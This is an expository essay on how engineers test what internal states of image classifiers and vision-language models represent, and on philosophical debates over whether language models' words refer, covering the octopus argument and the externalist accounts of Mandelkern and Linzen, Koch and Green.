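Researchers can test whether a system uses a state by changing that state, as in activation patching. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of an elm and a photograph of a beech. Researchers run it on the beech photograph again, but replace the activity in one layer with the activity recorded from the elm photograph. If the answer changes from "beech" to "elm", something in that layer affects which label the classifier gives.

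They can also remove the information that a probe relies on. Write **x** for the recorded list of numbers and **w** for the probe's weights. The engineers replace **x** with

**x** − (**w** · **x** / **w** · **w**) **w**,

which takes away the part of **x** that lies in the direction of **w**. The probe's weighted sum is then the same for every photograph, so the probe can no longer tell elms from other trees. If the classifier now misses more elms but does as well as before with oaks and pines, it was probably using that information. If nothing changes, the information may have been idle, or the classifier may have a second copy elsewhere. The engineers should also try removing a random direction, in case any damage of this size would have had the same effect.

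According to *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), researchers have used patching to find where visual evidence gains or loses influence in vision language models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Gandikota and Bau found components that track the part of the picture the model is describing. When they redirected these components to another part, the description changed to match. This is better evidence than a probe could give that the model uses the information in these components.

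Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that the deeper layers of a model often attend to the relevant part of a picture even when the model's answer is wrong. Making that part stand out, without retraining, raised accuracy in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. So these models could use the evidence but had not been using it fully. However, a model can attend to the right part of a picture without representing what kind of thing is there.

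Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, accepts that a trained network represents its subject as a whole, much as a highly simplified scientific model does. But he denies that we have good reason to believe in general that its units and layers stand for particular aspects of that subject. Intervening on an internal state can resolve this doubt only partly, and only for that state, because it shows how the state affects the network's answer but not what the state represents.

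### Right answers that do not depend on the kind

A classifier can also score well without responding to the kind. Suppose that in the test of 1,000 photographs, 45 of the 50 elms and 95 of the other 950 trees stand on paved streets. A network that prints "elm" whenever it detects paving will classify 45 elms and 855 other trees correctly. Its accuracy is 90%, compared with 80% for the classifier whose state fired for 40 elms and 190 other trees. Its output also carries about 0.115 bits of information about whether a photograph shows an elm, roughly twice as much as the other classifier's state.

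In shortcut learning, a network learns a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training photographs, and may fail when the two don't appear together. Surface texture can be such a feature. When Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify the result as an elephant.

The paving detector is a difficult case for Harding's criteria, because its state carries information about elms and the network uses that information to sort trees. If engineers patched the state from a street photograph into a woodland one, the answer would change to "elm", just as it would if the state responded to elms themselves. To find out whether the network is responding to elms or to paving, the engineers have to change the photographs. It is responding to paving if it stops printing "elm" when they put the same elm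 in a meadow, or starts printing "elm" when they put a pine on the pavement.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) applied this kind of test to optical illusions. A familiar illusion might show two lines that look unequal but are the same length. Making one line longer changes the right answer, but many models gave the same answer as before. They could score well on the standard pictures by relying on memorised templates or on answers that are common in text.

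Fu and colleagues also tested their models with blank pictures. Asked which of two objects was closer to the camera, the model with DINOv2 was right 65.3% of the time with the real picture and 59.7% with a blank one. So a score of 65% on this task is only weak evidence that a model has judged depth, even though guessing would give 50%. The direct reading from the encoder, by comparison, was right 88.7% of the time. To infer a system's internal states from its score, we need to know what it could have scored without information about the kind, and whether its answers change when the kind in the picture changes.

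### Elms or things that look like elms?

Suppose the engineers test the tree classifier as thoroughly as they can. They change the backgrounds, seasons and angles, and one state still fires for elms and hardly anything else. Patching shows that this state controls the answer. They have then ruled out paving and know which pattern of activity to study, but they still have to decide what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for researchers who study the insides of AI systems, calls the pattern the "vehicle" of a representation and what it represents the "content". Its example is a vision model that might represent dogs or only fluffy-looking things.

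A realistic plastic elm would make the state fire whether the state represents elms or things that look like elms, so the engineers can't tell which it represents by showing the network more photographs. If the state represents elms, something besides the photographs it fires for must tie it to them, as the liquid around Oscar tied his word "water" to H2O. Theories of content differ on what that something is.

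## Do an AI system's words inherit their reference from human speakers?

The word that a tree classifier prints can refer to elms even if the state that makes it print the word is about something else, because the word comes from people. Engineers write a list of labels, annotators attach one to each training photograph, and the finished system prints the label that goes with its strongest output. Suppose again that most of the trees labelled "elm" were beeches, so that the state inside the network may be about beeches. The annotators were still using the English word "elm", as Nora does, and they were wrong about the trees. So when the system prints "elm" under a photograph of a beech, the label is false, even if the state has done what training selected it to do.

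If the engineers replaced their list of labels with a French one, the system would print "orme" instead of "elm" under the same photographs, and nothing in the network would change. An engineer typed each label and meant it as an ordinary word, so the printed label is rather like a sign that a machine hangs on a tree, which can be wrong even if the machine has no intentions.

A language model is a harder case. It learns from a vast amount of human writing to predict the next piece of text, and many of the sentences it produces are new. If it writes "Elms are conifers", no engineer typed that sentence or meant anything by it.

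### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a well-known argument for doubting this in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers in place of one of the islanders. Even if it learns to use "coconut" exactly as they do, it has never been on land and cannot connect the word with coconuts, so Bender and Koller conclude that it does not know what the word means. They think a model that learns only from text is in the same position.

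Koch points out in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that the octopus fails a test also found in the description theory, which requires a speaker to be able to distinguish a word's referent from other things. Nora would fail it too, though she is better off than the octopus because she has at least seen trees. But if Kripke and Putnam are right, failing this test does not show that a word lacks reference.

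Whether the octopus knows what words mean is also a separate question from whether its messages are meaningful. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, note that Bender and Koller mainly argue that a system cannot learn meanings from text alone, and do not directly consider whether a system trained only on text could produce meaningful language. The octopus might have no idea what a coconut is and still send a false message about coconuts.

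### Where the training text came from

Mandelkern and Linzen compare two appearances of the same sentence. At a picnic, some ants by chance trace a pattern in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. The ants' pattern means nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano. He has read only one sentence about Peano, and it contained the same mistake, so his knowledge of Peano cannot explain the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen explain it by the history of the name he used, which goes back through other people's uses to Peano himself.

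Now suppose that engineers train a language model on the sentence Luke read, and the model repeats it. The strings in the training text, unlike the ants' pattern, have a history of people using them to refer to things. A sceptic will say that the model received only a string of symbols, and Mandelkern and Linzen agree with the sceptic that the shape of a string does not determine what it is about. But a user of the word does not have to know its history. Luke, for example, wrongly supposes that "Peano" goes back to whoever proved the theorem.

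They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learnt to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and to discuss Peano, most people would say that he had joined our linguistic community and was referring to Peano. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks reference requires more than text, but it is less helpful against someone who thinks reference requires intentions, because Izzy presumably has intentions, such as getting out.

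Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community in the relevant way. They count its apparently normal conversation as initial evidence that it does, but they do not claim to have proved that its words refer. They also consider whether a speaker must be able to draw some inferences with a word, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". A language model should be able to meet this requirement, since connections between words are what it learns best.

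In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag objects that a word's history does not determine its reference. The history of "water" may explain why it refers to H2O and not to XYZ, which nobody on Earth had encountered. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because every sample people called "water" also contained oxygen. Likewise, whenever people pointed to elms, they also pointed to leaves and bark. Ostertag considers adding that speakers defer to chemists, who apply "water" only to pure samples when they speak as scientists. But even chemists vary in what they count as water. For a bath, any ordinary water will do, while for some experiments the exact mixture of isotopes matters.

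The objection is sound against the view that history alone is enough for reference, which Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse. But it is a version of the problem about echidnas and mammals, and it arises for human speakers as much as for machines. Later users of "elm" only have to inherit its reference, without repeating whatever made the first uses refer to the trees and not to their bark.

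Ostertag's second worry is that language models may not meet Kripke's requirement that someone who learns a word intend to keep its reference. He accepts that no obstacle of principle remains if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not depend on deference, but he doubts that either condition holds. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention. They warn against demanding more of a model than of a child, who can refer without being able to say anything coherent about reference.

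### Borrowing a word without intending to

Koch assumes that language models have no mental states but argues that their words still refer. He begins with Martha, who has lived for years in an isolated community and first hears of Barack Obama when a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. Martha can now repeat this claim, ask whether it is true, or ask who Obama is. In each case she is talking about Obama, although her only belief about him is false.

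Like Devitt, Koch thinks that Martha needs no positive intention once she has learnt the name. It is enough that she does not intend to use it differently from the people she got it from. People use most words automatically and rarely have any further intention about them. A language model easily meets the condition of not intending to use a word differently, because Koch assumes it has no intentions at all.

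Learning the name requires more than lacking a contrary intention. Somebody who just happened to start making the sound "Obama" would not be talking about the former president. Koch therefore requires something that ensures the learner's use of the name continues earlier people's use. For people, this is normally the intention that Kripke described. Koch thinks Kripke included it to exclude cases like the aardvark called "Napoleon", and that a system whose design excludes such cases does not need it.

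1. A word keeps its reference when it passes to a new user if something ensures that the new user continues the existing practice of using it.
2. People wrote the training text, and their names and kind terms refer.
3. Training makes a language model use words as the text uses them, and the model cannot decide to use them differently.
4. So the names and kind terms in the model's output refer to what they refer to in the text.

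Koch extends the argument from names to kind terms, such as "gold", "tiger" and "elm tree", because Kripke thought that both pass from speaker to speaker in the same way. A model that learns only from text cannot name a kind by pointing to a sample, but people have already done that. Koch also includes words for social kinds, such as "money", if their use depends on examples and whatever objective type the examples belong to.

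He claims only that the words have a semantic referent. He does not try to settle whether the model itself picks anything out, the way Nora picks out the spruce she wants pruned.

### Does training continue the practice?

The third step is the most open to doubt. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green agrees with Koch's conclusion but objects to his claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts. A model represents words by their statistical distribution, and people may not. A person can look at a beach ball and call it red, which a model without perception cannot do.

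In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he was describing what engineers build models to do, not how the models do it. Borrowing a name also doesn't require the ability to perceive its bearer. This answers Green's examples, since a blind man can use "red" and Nora can use "elm". But it leaves open how closely a model must follow human usage for the practice to continue.

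Green also thinks Koch too quickly rejects the idea that later uses of a name require a positive intention to refer, because the intention might be implicit. If Martha told us that she had no intention of referring to anyone by "Obama", we would begin to doubt that she was referring to him. Koch can answer that her denial is surprising because people who use names normally have such intentions, which does not show that the intentions are necessary.

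Green prefers an argument based on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a "phatic act". Someone performs a phatic act by uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, whether or not they understand the words. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka", knowing that it is a Swahili sentence made of a noun and a verb but not knowing that it means "the dog barks". His words would still be about a dog, and what he said could be true. Dust that settled on the floor in the shape of the same sentence would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing the pattern. Green argues that language models are sensitive to grammar, so they perform phatic acts and their words have their usual meanings. Unlike Koch's argument, this covers words such as "every" and "if", which nobody introduced by naming anything.

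Koch objects that phatic acts require intentions too. If a speaker of English coughs and the cough sounds exactly like "go", she has not uttered the word. He adds that grammar is too general to connect a name with one person. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and uses it in a grammatical sentence, he has not referred to anyone, even if somebody has that name.

Green could answer that "Buguhajorishka", as Koch used it, did not come from any existing vocabulary, whereas a model's "elm" comes from English. This seems right, but the model's "elm" is the English word, and not just the same three letters, presumably because the model got it from English speakers. If so, Green's account also depends on the word's history. The account's main advantage is that it shows clearly how a sentence can be true even if whoever or whatever produced it did not understand it.

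Others, such as Wheeler, appeal to the intentions of a system's designers. This works well for a classifier's labels, which an engineer chose one by one. A language model's designers would need only a general intention that it use words as people do, which they can have without knowing what an elm is. But suppose engineers trained a model on Finnish newspapers, which they took to be meaningless test data. They had no intention about Finnish words, so on this view the output would mean nothing. Koch could say that training had continued the practice anyway. His view seems preferable here, since a Finn who read the output could form true or false beliefs from it about what had happened in Helsinki.

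### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept that a speaker can refer to something she knows nothing about, but they deny that anything can do so without intentions. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention settles which sort of bat she was talking about, even though the situation suggests the other sort. A language model has no such intention, so they conclude that nothing settles what its word "bat" means.

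Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a similar case, "Kim won't eat the kiwi", and say that the surrounding words usually show whether a model has written about the fruit or the bird. They add that BERT, an early language model, represents an ambiguous word by different lists of numbers in different contexts, and that these lists cluster by sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model encodes "bat" identically whatever it means. That may be true of the initial encoding, but it is not true of the representations BERT computes from it. When the context leaves both senses open, the output is still meaningful. It is enough to call it ambiguous, as Green does with the name "Aristotle", which could refer to the philosopher or the shipping magnate.

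Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that every word needs an intention behind it, even one with a single meaning in English. Marks on a page could mean anything, and "boot" means part of a car in Britain but only footwear in Canada, so a speaker has to pick out one community's conventions. The attitudes this requires can be implicit. Roughly, it is enough that a speaker has a concept for each word and that thoughts made up of these concepts explain what the speaker says. They deny that language models meet even this condition, because models split text into pieces that are often not meaningful units, learn only to predict the next piece, and use a kind of network that can learn from brain scans or protein structures instead of text.

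None of these facts is decisive. A person types "elm" one letter at a time, and the word still refers to elms even though no single letter means anything. An untrained network's versatility doesn't show what a trained network represents, just as a baby's ability to learn any language doesn't show that adults don't know English. The remaining fact, that the model was trained to predict text, raises the question of what functions its internal states have. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that such states can acquire functions that concern the world, so it would be premature to rule out implicit beliefs because of the training task alone.

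Hattiangadi and Schoubye admit one case in which the speaker's intention does not settle what her word means. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window, without knowing which sense of "bat" was meant, and reports that someone said so, her word has whatever meaning it had for the person she overheard. They think such cases are rare and that Sita is deferring to that person. But if a word can have a meaning that its user could not have chosen, Koch can ask why only deference could give it that meaning.

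### People refer, or words do

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the externalist account for both people and machines. In their view, a word is a kind of instruction to a person's cognitive system, and how it refers depends on that person's mind. They repeat Peter Strawson's claim that people, not words, refer. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same kind of data, and the message seems different because we suspect that Luke intended something by it.

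Mandelkern and Linzen can reply that readers' suspicions about a message's origin can be wrong. If Luke wrote the message, it is a false statement about Peano even if every reader thinks a computer virus produced it. Similarly, a trail made by ants means nothing, whatever readers suspect.

Baggio and Murphy have a better objection, which is that the externalist argument does not cover all words. It is hard to say what "democracy" would trace back to, and a language model has no obvious location for "here" to pick out. But they grant that the argument applies to a narrow class of words that includes names and kind terms. "Elm" is a kind term, so their objection does not apply to it.

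They also want to be able to judge what models write. If a model writes in a biography that Peano taught in Bologna, people need to be able to call the statement false, not just false on someone's interpretation. Baggio and Murphy therefore suggest that a model's summary of articles on electrons can be about electrons even though neither the model nor its words refer to them. It is unclear how much this leaves in dispute, because a statement that is about electrons, and is false if electrons are not as it describes them, has what Koch wanted reference to provide.

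### Chatbots, and systems unlike people

In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Patrick Butlin goes beyond reference and considers whether a machine could have the concepts that people express with their words. He answers that a pure language model could not, because it performs only linguistic tasks and so does not need to represent anything beyond language. A chatbot that also performed tasks concerning the rest of the world could share people's concepts through language, as social externalists such as Burge think that Alf shares his doctor's concept of arthritis.

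Suppose one system only continues text, while another takes orders for a nursery and has the trees delivered. Both produce the sentence "Your five elms will arrive on Tuesday." On Butlin's view, only the second system is a candidate for having the concept of an elm, because its actions can succeed or fail depending on which trees arrive. This condition is plausible for having a concept but less so for reference, since readers who came across the first system's sentence in a story would know what "elms" meant.

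In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings. They propose "anthropocentric abstraction", removing the features of a theory that merely reflect how humans communicate and keeping a more general pattern that other systems could fit. Mandelkern and Linzen doubt that the theories need so much revision to apply to language models.

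Koch applies the method to Evans's idea that a name refers to the main source of the speaker's information. By information, Evans meant beliefs and similar states. But a notebook can store information without believing anything, and a language model stores data about which words tend to occur near "elm". We can then ask what was the main source of the information that the people who wrote the training text associated with "elm", and the answer is presumably elms. It's hard to know when to stop abstracting in this way, though. A theorist who removes beliefs and intentions from a theory needs some independent reason to think that what remains is still a theory of reference.

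### What poor accuracy would change

If language models produce no meaning at all, their accuracy doesn't affect whether their words have meaning. Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that uses "coconut" perfectly, and still deny that it knows what the word means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a model's "hallucinations" as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation, but they consider its other sentences equally meaningless.

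If a model's words do refer, its errors about a subject make little difference to that. Mandelkern and Linzen say that a model may be "totally incompetent" about a subject and that this would not obviously prevent its words from referring. A model that wrote that elms are conifers would still have written something false about elms, whether it was repeating people like Nora or had combined true sentences badly.

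A failure to continue people's use of the word is more serious. If faulty training made a model write "elm" wherever people would write "refrigerator", Koch's third step would be false of that word, and his argument would no longer show that it refers to elms. Koch also limits his conclusion to models whose training data are large and good enough. On the version of Evans's theory that Koch adapts, the source of the errors would matter too. If nearly all the information about "elms" in the training text had come from people looking at beeches, the model's word might refer to beeches, but so might the writers' own word.

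Butlin's chatbot could presumably make some mistakes and still have the concept of an elm, since Alf keeps his concept despite his mistakes. If the chatbot sent beeches to everyone who ordered elms and never changed what it did in response to complaints, it would be harder to credit with the concept. The word "elm" in its messages would still refer to elms, which is why the customers could complain.

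A model's errors could change what a word refers to if people adopted them. Suppose millions of people learnt to recognise elms from an app that regularly called beeches "elms", and nobody consulted botanists any more. The app would be wrong at first, but the word might eventually come to refer to beeches, as the settlers' word came to refer to spruces.

### A truth value without understanding

Inherited reference gives a model's sentence a truth value. If Nora asks a chatbot what was growing behind her aunt's house and it answers "an elm", whether the answer is right depends on what was growing there, and she can go and check. The answer has a truth value whether or not the chatbot understood her question.

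Whether a language model understands "elm" depends on what understanding requires. A model that describes the lopsided leaves and papery seeds of elms might meet Putnam's standard for acquiring the word more easily than Nora does. A model that receives only text could not meet Dummett's standard, because it has no way to judge whether a particular tree is an elm. For Butlin, what the system does with the word besides producing more text would matter.

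A system may also print a word that refers to elms without having any internal state that is about them. Suppose a programmer writes a few lines of code that make a handheld device print "This is an elm" whenever someone presses a button. If a visitor points the device at a spruce and presses the button, the sentence is false, but nothing inside the device has mistaken the spruce for an elm.
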